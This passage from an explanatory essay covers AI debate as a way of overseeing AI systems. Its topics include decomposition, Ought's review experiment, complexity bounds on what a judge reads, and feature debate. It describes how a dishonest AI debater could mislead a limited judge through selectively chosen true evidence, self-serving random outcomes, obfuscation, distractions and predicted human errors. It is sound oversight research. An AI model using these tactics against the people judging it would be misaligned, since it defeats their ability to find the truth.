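Some statistics do not combine as directly as counts. For example, the medians of two halves of a data set do not determine the median of the whole. The debaters can replace the claim that the median is 40 with two counts, one showing that at least half the values are 40 or less and the other that at least half are 40 or more. They can then narrow a dispute about either count in the usual way.

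Part of the question about cosmic inflation can also be narrowed. Cosmologists test theories of the early universe partly by measuring how strongly brightness at one point in the sky correlates with brightness at another. The correlation at a given distance is an average over pairs of pixels that far apart. The 10 billion pixels form about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs in total, so 66 halvings would be enough to reduce a dispute about the average to one pair. But debaters who agree on every correlation may still disagree about whether inflation explains them better than another theory does, and no single pair of pixels can settle that.

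### Where the method breaks down

Narrowing the dispute to one fragment assumes that the question can be broken into parts, that the debaters can compute a value for every part, and that the judge understands how the debaters specify the parts.

The judge can easily understand an image divided into squares, but other divisions may be less clear. Suppose the debaters are counting the documents in a lawsuit's archive that show negligence, and Alice divides them into those about safety and those about cost. A memo on cheaper brakes fits both groups, so the judge cannot tell whether Alice has counted it twice, and Alice can move it from one group to the other when Bob challenges her. Dividing the archive by document number solves this problem.

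The right way to divide the archive depends on the question. Dividing it by document number would not work for counting the different people named in it, because adding up the counts for separate documents could count a person who appears in 40 documents 40 times. The debaters could divide the names alphabetically instead. If Alice has counted somebody who does not appear, Bob can narrow the dispute to that name, and Alice will have no document to show. If she has left somebody out, Bob can reveal a document that names them.

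The debaters may be unable to compute the parts even when one of them knows the whole fairly well. Alice could estimate the number of galaxies by counting those in 100 random tiles, less than 1% of the image, and scaling up. Her total might be off by only a few percent, but she would have no reliable count for whichever square Bob challenged. She would have to survey the whole image to defend her estimate.

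Sometimes neither debater can do the work. *Refereed Learning* considers a judge who must choose the more accurate of two AI models, which may differ on only a few of their possible inputs. A 100-bit input has about 10³⁰ possible values. Debaters who can only try inputs one at a time may have to try a large fraction of them to learn which model is better, although the judge's own work remains small. A dishonest debater may also create such difficulties on purpose, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) looks for a protocol in which nobody can win by splitting an easy problem into parts too hard for an honest opponent.

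Decomposing a question may also fail because every part of an answer looks acceptable while the whole is false. Irving and colleagues give the example of a dispute about the result of a computer simulation. If the simulation involves no randomness, the debaters can repeatedly halve the disputed section until a single step remains, and the judge checks that step.

If each step contains some randomness, Alice can choose the random outcomes that suit her. For example, suppose a quantity goes up or down by one with equal probability at each of 1,000 steps, and Alice reports that it went up every time. Bob cannot object to any single step, since each rise was as likely as a fall, but a fair simulation would produce this result only about once in 10³⁰¹ runs.

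Bob could point out that Alice's simulation never goes down, and in this case the judge would probably understand. Irving and colleagues doubted that such an obvious sign exists in general. Bob could also present another plausible run with a different result, but a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a fair sample. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make the simulation checkable again, but they thought practical AI systems probably couldn't learn the resulting protocol, and they left the problem open.

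### Combining many pieces of evidence

A debate follows one line of argument, but many judgments depend on combining several. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, until they disagree about only one consideration. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure whether it gives the right result in general.

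Evidence does sometimes combine by addition. If several clues are independent, each multiplies the odds by some factor, so the logarithms of the factors add. Twenty such clues that each favour an answer by 1.2 to 1 together favour it by about 38 to 1. Alice could state the combined strength of all the clues and of each group, and Bob could narrow the dispute to a clue whose strength she had exaggerated.

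Irving and colleagues make a similar proposal for arguments built from many weak clues, which an opponent could normally defeat, unfairly, by refuting a single point. Debaters would state their confidence in each point, and the opponent could attack a weak point only if its stated confidence was too high. But if Alice dishonestly rates each of the twenty clues at 1.3 to 1 instead of 1.2 to 1, the combined odds rise from 38 to about 190 to 1. A judge who examined one clue could hardly tell the difference, as with one extra galaxy in each tile. Irving and colleagues warned that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments could show whether such debates work.

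The clues may not be independent either. Twenty newspaper articles may all repeat one report from a news agency. Each is genuine, and Alice may have rated each correctly on its own, but together they are worth 1.2 to 1 instead of 38 to 1. Bob can reveal two articles with the same wording and argue that they share a source. The judge then has to understand why this matters, because the mistake is in how Alice combined the articles and can't be found in any one of them.

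Li and colleagues give up on exact reductions and require arguments that still hold despite a few errors. In one of their examples, everyone agrees to accept a claim if most published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she listed as supporting it. Bob can pick a paper from her list at random, without knowing which are wrong, and has at least a 25% chance of catching her. Eleven independent picks would raise this to about 96%.

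If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive to errors, and Alice then loses, even if exactly 50 papers do support the claim. This rule seems reasonable when it takes judgment to decide whether a paper supports a claim, but it means that their method cannot settle close questions by counting papers.

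### Judges who see only a few statements

The count of galaxies suits a judge who can follow only a few statements at a time. In each round, the judge needs the agreed rules, the disputed total, Alice's four numbers and Bob's choice, and can forget everything else from earlier rounds. Without the rules in view, Alice could count only bright galaxies when she states the total and include faint ones when Bob reaches a tile. In the thousand-page proof, the judge must also remember Alice's opening claim that a particular lemma contains the first mistake. Irving and colleagues point out that this claim bars her from going on to reject one earlier statement after another. A judge who had forgotten the claim would not notice if she did.

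The research organisation Ought (2020) tested an extreme version in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. One expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert chose quotations to rebut them. Some judges saw the main claim and the smaller claims, while others saw one smaller claim and its quotations. Ought accepted the main claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

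Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, Ought classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, accepting one of the 25 false claims and rejecting 14 of the 24 true ones. But it chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, and other cut-offs it reported gave between 55% and 67%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The experiment also differed from a debate because the rebutting expert could only quote the review, not explain what was wrong.

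This restriction mattered most when evidence was missing. With one set of cut-offs, Ought accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases the judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the political message was the reason. The reviewer in fact valued the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebutting expert had no quotation that could expose the gap. A debater allowed to use their own words could have pointed it out in one sentence, and Ought suggested allowing such explanations.

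Overall impressions caused a different problem. A paragraph in one film review described how a woman called Ruth puts up with everyday rudeness until she snaps. Ought found that the paragraph as a whole was favourable to the film, although no single sentence conveyed much about the film's quality. It hoped that larger arguments with more steps would capture such cases but had not tested this. The judge could read this paragraph in full, but could not read an entire archive to assess its tone. The debaters could count the favourable and unfavourable passages, but a reader's impression also depends on emphasis and order, which a count leaves out.

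## How few bits the judge must read in theory

In the dispute over galaxies, the judge heard 28 numbers and looked at one of 16,384 tiles. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory and communication they require, can be used to work out how much less information a judge could need. The amounts are surprisingly small, but they assume a judge who follows a fixed rule that both debaters know.

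Irving and colleagues first asked what a judge with limited time can settle. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size n, such as n² or n³. On its own, such a judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If one adviser may show it a solution to check, it can solve those in the larger class NP. If an opponent may then attack that solution, the judge can solve problems one level higher in this hierarchy of classes, and each further round of replies adds another level.

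When the number of rounds may also grow polynomially with n, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer if the debaters play perfectly. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns and the simulation of a physical process for exponentially many steps. They offered the result as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits the underlying equivalence between debates and PSPACE to much earlier work, which Chandra and Stockmeyer began in 1976.

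The theorem leaves open how many bits the judge must read, because a polynomial-time judge has time to read everything. Reading n bits takes about n steps, so a judge allowed n² steps could read the 10-gigapixel sky image more than 200 billion times.

### Hearing only a few bits of a debate

Complexity theorists had already studied judges who miss most of what the debaters say. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to catch more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They proved that a debate format can let the voter judge reliably from a few randomly chosen bits for exactly the problems in PSPACE. The number of bits does not grow with n, but the voter needs more coin tosses to choose positions in a longer debate.

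In an ordinary debate, this voter would miss a lie in a single sentence. The format therefore makes the candidates write each move in a redundant code, in which a small change to the message alters a large share of the encoded bits. At the end, the candidate arguing for "yes" adds a proof that an ordinary judge would have accepted the decoded debate, or that the opponent encoded a move badly. Any lie then affects so many places that a random check has a good chance of detecting it. If the right answer is "no", a single check may miss the lie up to half the time, but ten independent checks would all miss it less than once in a thousand.

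Later work shortened the debate and reduced the memory the judge needs. Drucker explains that in earlier constructions each player had to describe all previous moves on every turn, which made the transcript at least quadratically longer. Drucker's debates are nearly as short as the computation an ordinary judge would perform. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) shows that for every problem in P, a judge can read the whole debate while remembering only a fixed amount, somewhat like the judge who can hold only three statements in mind. One debater must report several readings at every step, and the judge secretly checks just one of them throughout a round.

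None of these results limits how much of the underlying material the judge reads. The busy voter has the whole question available and saves effort only on the debate about it. If the question includes a lawsuit's archive, most of the effort is in reading the archive, which these results don't count.

### Counting every bit the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits the judge reads from the material and the debate together. In their model, the judge and both debaters know a yes-or-no function f of n bits, such as whether the number of ones is odd. One debater, Alice, argues that the answer for a particular input is 0 (no), and the other, Bob, argues that it is 1 (yes). They take turns writing single bits until the transcript reaches a length fixed in advance.

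The judge then reads bits one at a time from either the input or the transcript, and may use what it has already read to choose the next position. After reading at most ℓ bits, it announces 0 or 1. The protocol is valid if, for every input, the debater with the right answer can win whatever the opponent writes. The debate query complexity of f, DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which a valid protocol exists, however long the transcript is.

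Brown-Cohen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the debaters see the input. They define the model so that the debaters do not know the input, but soon add that both debaters see it. The proofs require both debaters to see it, because their strategies depend on the input and Alice could not write out a computation on bits she had never seen.

To see why the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits, consider a judge who reads only three bits. The first position is always the same, because the judge hasn't read anything yet. The second can depend on whether the first bit was 0 or 1, so there are two possible positions, and for the third there are four. Across all possible inputs and debates, this judge can look at only 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different positions. A judge who reads ℓ bits can look at no more than 2^ℓ − 1 positions.

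Suppose the function depends on every input bit. For each position, there are then two inputs that differ only at that position and have different right answers. If the judge can never look at that position, it treats the two inputs identically, so a debater who can force a win on one can also force a win on the other. The judge must get one of them wrong. A valid protocol therefore needs all n input positions to be among those the judge might read:

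2^ℓ − 1 ≥ n, so ℓ ≥ log₂(n + 1)

Doubling the material raises this minimum by only one bit. For some questions, the judge needs to read barely more than the minimum. If the question is whether any of n bits is a 1, Bob can write the position of a 1. The judge reads that position, which takes about log₂ n bits, and then the single bit there. The previous section counted this sort of dispute as one revelation, without counting the bits the judge reads to learn where to look.

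### Finding one false gate

For harder questions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination. They represent the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one by a simple rule. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the circuit has s gates, the debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice writes the output of every gate.
2. Bob writes the number of one gate.
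3. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ s bits, rounded up. It then reads Alice's value for the gate and the two values that feed into it, whether these are in Alice's list or in the input.
4. Bob wins if Alice's value breaks the gate's rule. He also wins if he has named the final gate and Alice's value for it is 1, because she has then conceded. Otherwise Alice wins.

The judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. If the right answer is 0, Alice can write the correct value of every gate, and Bob has no error to point to. If the right answer is 1 but Alice writes 0 for the final gate, her list contains an error. At the first error, both inputs to the gate are correct but Alice's output is wrong, so Bob can win by naming that gate.

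The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The eight bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 contain five ones, so their parity is 1. Seven gates can compute this if each outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Alice has to argue that the parity is 0, so she lies about gate 6.

| Gate | Inputs | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bits 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
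| 2 | Bits 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Bits 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Bits 7 and 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Gates 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Gates 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | Gates 5 and 6 | 1 | 0 |

Alice's value for gate 7 is false, but it follows correctly from the values she gave for gates 5 and 6. Bob therefore names gate 6 by writing 110, which is 6 in binary. The judge reads those three bits and Alice's values for gate 6 and its inputs, gates 3 and 4. All three values are 1, but gate 6 should output 0 when both inputs are 1, so Alice loses.

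The judge has read six bits, none of them from the input. If Alice had lied about gate 4 instead, the judge would have had to read input bits 7 and 8. Reading six bits saves little when the whole input has eight, but the saving grows quickly with the size of the input. Computing the parity of a million bits takes 999,999 gates, and the judge needs to read only 23 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a method that does not require Alice to list every gate. The debaters start at the output of a circuit of AND and OR gates and take turns choosing which input of the current gate to follow, until they reach a single bit of the material. The judge reads one bit for each layer of gates, plus the bit of material at the end. This is a small number for shallow circuits, but for a circuit with n² gates in n layers the judge may have to read n + 1 bits, compared with 2 log₂ n + 3 under cross-examination.

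The name comes from an earlier version of the idea, which *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) credits to Barnes and Christiano, two of the OpenAI researchers behind *Writeup*. In that version, debaters can question independent copies of each other that cannot communicate. For example, Bob might ask a copy of Alice which tile a galaxy on a border belongs to. The copy doesn't know which tile Bob has challenged, so Alice can't change her answer to suit the challenge. Having to write every gate value before Bob chooses one prevents her from doing this in the same way. Questioning copies also lets the debaters argue about computations too long for anybody to write out. This extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

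### The sky in 53 bits

If the sky image uses 24 bits for the colour of each pixel, its 10 billion pixels take up 2.4 × 10¹¹ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 37.8, so if the answer can depend on every bit, the judge must read at least 38 bits.

Suppose the computation that answers the question has 2⁵⁰ gates, or about 4,700 for every bit of the image. Under cross-examination, the judge needs to read at most 53 bits, little more than the colour data of two pixels. If the computation were a thousand times larger, the judge would need to read about ten more bits.

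In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that a million-bit input needs "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum for a million bits, and the number that cross-examination needs depends on the size of the circuit:

| Computation on a million bits | Gates | Bits that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 999,999 | 23 |
| A thousand gates per input bit | 10⁹ | 33 |
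| n² gates | 10¹² | 43 |
| n³ gates | 10¹⁸ | 63 |

All these figures are tiny compared with a million, so debate still spares the judge nearly all the reading. But the judge of a hard problem might need to read three times as many bits as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest.

Mathematicians are unlikely to close the gap between the two bounds soon. Suppose somebody proved that the judge must read at least log₂ n + 6 bits for some problem in NP, which is six more than the basic minimum and about 44 for the sky image. Because cross-examination needs only log₂ s + 3 bits, every circuit for that problem would have to contain at least 8n gates. The best comparable lower bound that researchers have proved is about 5n, so such a proof would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

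### Problems without a small circuit

For some problems in PSPACE, such as perfect play in long games, nobody knows of a circuit of manageable size that solves them. Listing the gates of an exponentially large circuit would be impractical, and even the index of a single gate could be about as long as the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this by cross-examining the judge's computation instead of the solution to the problem.

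The debaters first hold an ordinary debate of polynomial length. An ordinary judge would have to read all of it, but that judge's rule fits in a circuit of polynomial size. Alice then writes down the value of every gate when the circuit runs on the input and the finished debate, and Bob names a gate that he says is wrong. The actual judge checks only that gate. If the circuit has n³ gates, the judge reads about 3 log₂ n + 3 bits. For the sky image, that is 117 bits, or about five pixels.

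The method works for every problem in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the solver may use a polynomial amount of advice, which can depend on the input's length but not its contents. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that PSPACE/poly contains exactly the functions whose debate query complexity is at most a constant times log n.

For the other half of the proof, suppose a judge reads a log₂ n bits, for some constant a. By the counting argument, there are fewer than n^a positions the judge could ever look at. A table of polynomial size can therefore list where to look next after every possible sequence of bits, and this table can serve as the advice. The transcript might be enormous, but the debaters can skip every round that the judge could never look at. When a round is skipped, an honest debater imagines an arbitrary reply from the opponent and continues as if the opponent had given it.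 The debate then has polynomial length, so it can be decided in PSPACE/poly. Limiting the judge to logarithmically many bits therefore does not make debate less powerful in this model.

Letting the judge choose positions at random does not help much either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take two inputs that differ in one bit and have different right answers. Alice argues as she honestly would on the input whose answer is 0, and Bob argues as he honestly would on the other. The resulting transcript could have come from either input, so a judge who doesn't read the bit that differs can't tell which input is the real one, as in the hidden coin example.

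A judge who reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits can reach fewer than n/8 positions for any one set of random choices. There is one such pair of inputs for every input position, so the judge misses the deciding bit in at least seven eighths of the pairs and gets one input wrong in each of those pairs. The judge's error rate on these inputs is therefore at least 7/16. To be right two thirds of the time, the judge must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, or 35 for the sky image. This is consistent with the result of Condon and colleagues, whose voter reads a fixed number of bits of the debate but has free access to the input.

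### What the count leaves out

The judge can read only 53 bits because the debaters do a great deal of work. Alice's list of 2⁵⁰ gate values would fill about 140 terabytes, compared with 30 gigabytes for the image itself. Writing the list at a billion values a second would take her 13 days. In the model, both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the false gate, but debaters with limited power may miss it.

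The model also assumes that any bit the judge looks up is genuine. If Alice committed to her list with a hash tree that had a separate leaf for each value, every value the judge checked would come with 50 hashes, or about 1.6 kilobytes. Software can check these easily, but they contain far more data than the 53 bits. The judge must also know the type of the disputed gate and which values feed into it. In a regular circuit, a short formula gives both from the gate's number. An irregular circuit would need a lookup table about as large as the computation.

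The more serious difficulty is that the judge's rule must be a known circuit. For parity, the circuit captures the whole question. But for a question like whether the sky image supports cosmic inflation, somebody would first have to write a program that answers it. Cross-examination could then establish what the program outputs, but not whether that answer is right.

The same applies when the judge is a neural network. If the debaters have a complete copy of the network, they can in principle treat its arithmetic as a very large circuit and argue about one operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the judge is a large language model or another opaque system whose structure the debaters cannot exploit. Alice could not then write out the judge's computation, so the proof that a few bits are enough would no longer apply.

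People need more than three bits to recognise anything. The tile that ended the dispute over galaxies was about 780 pixels wide and contained roughly 15 million bits of colour data. The judge had to recognise the galaxies in it, and nobody can break that recognition down into gates for a debater to list.

### Putting questions to people

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgment as an oracle that a computation can consult. Alice writes out the computation, including the answers she expects people to give, and a person answers a question only if the step Bob disputes calls for human judgment. If people always answer the same question in the same way, the number of human answers needed does not grow with the length of the computation. An honest debater needs only polynomial time if it can predict human answers accurately. To check a long contract, for example, people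 might read a small, fixed number of sentences.

This method depends on an opponent. The 2023 paper points out that the theorems behind random spot checks of a single adviser's proof fail once a computation can consult such an oracle. One of these theorems, the PCP theorem, also underlies the result of Condon and colleagues. With two debaters, Bob can direct the judge to the error, so the judge need not find it by chance.

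People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed the version described earlier, in which Alice reports probabilities. In one example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. If Alice estimates that three quarters of people would say a study has such a flaw and Bob objects, human raters settle the dispute.

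The number of raters is fixed but very large. The protocol requires 192d² log 100 answers, where d is again 150 times K, the computation's sensitivity to small errors in human judgments. If K is 1 and the logarithm is natural, a single objection requires about 20 million answers. The constants in proofs like this are rarely made as small as possible, and a computer-checked version of this one uses different constants. The number of answers also grows with the square of K, and for some computations K grows in proportion to the number of steps, in which case the protocol saves nothing.

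Human judgment can also be wrong, and the 2023 paper leaves open what happens if the oracle answers some questions incorrectly. Cross-examination makes such errors more dangerous because a debater chooses which step the judge sees. Suppose people misjudge one step in a thousand, and an honest computation contains a million steps that need human judgment. People would then misjudge about a thousand of those steps. If a dishonest Bob can predict one of these mistakes, he could defeat an honest Alice by showing the judge that step, even though the judge is 99.9% accurate on average.

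Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) leave open how questions about human values would affect the total amount of reading. Li and colleagues study a related quantity, the number of human judgments that debaters must consult or predict to find a flaw. In their setting, Alice breaks an argument into smaller claims over d levels, and a number ρ measures how sensitive each step is to errors. It equals 4 when Alice says that two thirds of the papers support a claim, which matches Bob's one-in-four chance of catching a lie with a random pick.

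Li and colleagues prove that finding a flawed claim takes on the order of ρ^d questions if the debaters can learn about human judgment only by asking one question at a time. Their protocol comes close to this limit. With ρ = 4 and d = 10 levels, ρ^d is about a million, whereas checking every claim would take about 10²⁰ questions if each claim split into 99 smaller ones. All previous theoretical work on debate has treated human judgment as a black box, and they conclude that any further progress will require theorists to stop doing so.

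## True fragments that mislead a judge with a small budget

The judge in the previous section needs to read very little because the debaters also make claims about material the judge never sees. If the debaters can only show fragments, the judge may be misled by selective evidence, which is a set of true fragments that points to a false answer because of how someone chose them. *Strategic Argumentation*, an economic analysis of persuasion without lying, gives everyday examples. An academic can present results selectively without fabricating any, a journalist can leave out bad news about a favourite candidate, and a lobbyist can hide an unfavourable analysis.

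### Six reports out of a thousand

Suppose a manufacturer has tested a device 1,000 times, and it passed 900 of the tests. The judge cannot read all 1,000 reports and considers the device equally likely to be sound or defective. The judge knows that a sound device passes each test with 90% probability and a defective one with 50% probability. Alice honestly argues that the device is sound, Bob argues that it is defective, and each may show the judge three reports.

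Bob shows three failures and Alice shows three passes. A failure is five times as likely from a defective device as from a sound one, so Bob's reports multiply the odds of a defect by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. A pass is only 1.8 times as likely from a sound device as from a defective one, so Alice's three reports reduce those odds by a factor of about 5.8. A judge who takes the reports at face value is about 96% sure that the device is defective.

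Neither debater lied, and both had the same budget. Alice would need nine passes to outweigh Bob's three failures. A larger budget for both would at first make things worse, because each further pair of reports favours Bob. He would run out of failures after 100 rounds and have to show irrelevant pages, but the odds would not favour Alice until round 274.

Alice can correct some misleading selections by showing fragments of her own. If Bob shows a failure from a test run at the wrong voltage, and the next report in the file records the mistake, she can show that report. But no single report contradicts the impression that the device often fails. To correct that impression, Alice would have to claim that only 100 of the 1,000 tests were failures, and the debaters could settle that claim by repeatedly dividing the total, as they did with the galaxies.

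A shrewder judge would not be misled by Bob's choice, but would not learn the answer either. A sound device would produce about 100 failures in 1,000 tests and a defective one about 500, so in either case Bob could find three failures and Alice could find three passes. The six reports would look the same whichever debater was right, so this judge should stay at 50%.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of debates like this one, which they call feature debate. They took the idea from the hidden-digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, in which the debaters reveal pixels. In the model, a world is an infinite list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The judge knows how probable every possible world is. The question asks for the value of some function f of the features, which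 also lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 or 0. The debate has five steps:

1. Both debaters see the whole world w, and at the same moment they state their answers, a₁ and a₂.
2. A random draw decides who speaks first.
3. The debaters take turns revealing one feature each for N rounds, so the judge sees 2N features. Nobody may reveal a feature twice.
4. The judge calculates the posterior mean m, which is the average value of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by their probability.
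5. Debater 1 receives |m − a₂| − |m − a₁|, and debater 2 receives the negative of that amount.

A debater therefore does well if its answer is closer to the judge's final belief than the opponent's. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about features. They assume the judge can check one feature per debate, so an opponent who points out a lie can have it exposed and punished. The judge also treats the features as if they had been revealed by chance, ignoring that two debaters with a stake in the outcome chose them.

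Once the answers are fixed, one debater wants m to be as high as possible and the other wants it as low as possible. Write k for the total number of revelations, 2N, and i₁ to iₖ for the features revealed in turn. If the debater who wants a high value speaks first and both play perfectly, the judge's final belief is

m↑↓ = max over i₁, min over i₂, …, max over iₖ₋₁, min over iₖ of m

If the debater who wants a low value speaks first, it is

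m↓↑ = min over i₁, max over i₂, …, min over iₖ₋₁, max over iₖ of m

Speaking second never hurts, because the second debater can respond to what the first has shown. So m↑↓ is never greater than m↓↑. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly the numbers from m↑↓ to m↓↑. The winning answer can therefore miss the truth f(w) by as much as

the larger of |m↑↓ − f(w)| and |m↓↑ − f(w)|

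For example, let four features be independent fair bits, and let f be the share that equal 1. Their actual values are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the true answer is 0.75. The order of speaking doesn't matter here.

| Rounds | Debater who wants a high value reveals | Debater who wants a low value reveals | Judge's final belief | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0, then an irrelevant feature | 0.625 | 0.125 |
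| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, then two irrelevant features | 0.75 | 0 |

The debaters make four revelations in two rounds, enough to show all four bits. But the debater who wants a low value wastes a turn instead of revealing another 1, so the judge has to count the missing bit as one half.

The guarantee for feature debate depends on N, not 2N, because the opponent may waste its N turns. Kovařík and Carey prove that an N-round debate leads to the true answer whenever f depends on at most N features. Either debater can reveal all of those features in its own N turns, whatever the opponent does, and the judge's belief then equals f(w). The debater who wants a high value can therefore keep m from ending below f(w), and the debater who wants a low value can keep it from ending above, so both m↑↓ and m↓↑ must equal f(w).

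This guarantee is of little use for a large query. If the answer depends on every pixel of the 10-gigapixel sky image, the guarantee requires 10 billion rounds and a budget large enough for each debater to show the whole image.

### Too few rounds

A debate can fail completely if it is even one round too short. Kovařík and Carey's simplest case is a question about whether several conditions all hold, such as whether a device passed all ten of its mandatory tests. If it did, Alice must show all ten reports to prove it, while Bob only has to avoid showing any of them. With nine rounds and a judge who considers each test a fair coin toss, Alice can raise the judge's belief that the device passed every test only to 50%.

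Kovařík and Carey produce the maximum error of 1 by letting each feature be any number between 0 and 1 and counting only an exact 1 as a pass. The judge assigns zero probability to every feature being exactly 1, and so is certain that the answer is no until Alice shows the last feature. Less extreme constructions come close to this error. If a device has only a 1 in 100 chance of passing each test, a judge who has seen the results of nine of the ten tests, all passes, is still 99% sure that the answer is no.

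The judge makes this mistake only by ignoring what Bob has not shown. Bob could have won by showing a single failed test, so if he has read the reports, his failure to show one suggests that there was none.

Bob can also use up Alice's turns. For example, the archive might contain a memo saying the test equipment was faulty, which would make every result worthless, and another saying engineers had repaired it before testing began. The judge's initial estimate leaves out both memos because neither was likely to exist. When Bob reveals the fault memo, the judge's belief that the device is sound drops to zero, and Alice must use a turn to reveal the repair memo.

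Kovařík and Carey write this as a function S(x, y) that multiplies the original f. S is 0 if the problem is present (x = 1) without its remedy (y ≠ 1), and 1 otherwise. They then add many such problems, or problems that take several features to explain away. If Bob can raise each of these distractions in one turn and Alice needs three turns to explain it away, then in ten rounds she can answer only three of his ten and never gets to her own evidence.

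### Parity with and without claims

Parity is the hardest case for feature debate. Suppose the question is whether a million independent fair bits contain an odd number of ones, and the debaters have revealed all but one bit. The last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the judge still gives each answer a 50% chance. If there are fewer than a million rounds, either debater can keep the judge at 50% by revealing only irrelevant features. The only optimal answer is then one half, which is off by one half whether the true answer is 0 or 1.

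If the bits are not fair, the judge can swing between near-certainties instead. Suppose each of ten bits has a 1% chance of being a 1, but in the actual world all ten are ones. At first the judge puts the chance of an odd number of ones at 9%. After one 1 is revealed, the chance is 92%, after two it is 7%, and after three it is 93%. As long as some of the ten bits remain hidden, the last speaker can choose the result by revealing either another 1 or something irrelevant.

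Because of cases like this, Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the order in which the debaters speak changes the outcome. A large difference means a large worst-case error, since that error is at least half the gap between the two outcomes, m↑↓ and m↓↑. But finding no difference proves little. With fair bits, both orders leave the judge at 50%, and in the one-round example with four features, both lead to 0.5 when the truth is 0.75.

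In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model, by contrast, a judge can decide the parity of a million bits by reading only 23 bits. The two results are compatible because debaters in feature debate can only reveal bits of the input, whereas in cross-examination Alice also makes claims about the parity of groups of bits, which Bob can challenge.

The repeated division that settled the dispute over galaxies shows the difference most simply. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a million bits contain an even number of ones. In each round, she states the parity of each half of the disputed part, and Bob chooses which half to dispute next. Within 20 rounds, they are down to one bit, which the judge checks after hearing at most 40 values from Alice and 20 choices from Bob. That bit decides the debate because Alice's answer for the whole million has committed her to a false value for it. In feature debate,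 the judge could have learned nothing about the parity from that bit alone.

The judge in feature debate estimates the hidden bits from their probabilities, while the judge in the halving debate only checks whether Alice has contradicted herself or the input.

Kovařík and Carey were aware of this gap in their model. They consider high-level claims that bind the debaters critical to debate's success, and suggest modelling them with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another. Debaters would make claims about any point in the network. But they warn that such networks are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation to use, so the approach may help theorists more than people who build debate systems.

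Parity is a reason not to limit debaters to quotations or pixels unless a few of them could settle the question. Debaters should be able to state totals, majorities and other facts about groups of fragments. The judge should record these claims and treat any that the opponent doesn't challenge as conceded. A small budget for revealing fragments is then much less of a problem, though a limit on the number or length of claims could cause the same failure. The debaters must also be able to work out the value for each group, which is easy for parity but not for many other questions.

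### Independent evidence and unequal importance

Some questions are easier than parity even without claims. Kovařík and Carey consider an unknown yes-or-no fact about which each feature gives independent evidence. The test reports are an example, since the results do not affect one another once it is settled whether the device is sound. The logarithms of the odds then add up:

final log-odds = initial log-odds + strength of Alice's N best fragments − strength of Bob's N best fragments

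Each debater shows its strongest evidence, the order of speaking does not matter, and there is only one optimal answer. The judge's error is the difference between the evidence that each debater has not shown. After three rounds about the device, Alice has 897 passes left, each worth 0.59 in natural log-odds, for a total of 527. Bob has 97 failures left, each worth 1.61, for a total of 156. The judge's final log-odds are therefore wrong by 371, and the judge is 96% confident that the device is defective when the full evidence makes it almost certain that the device is sound.

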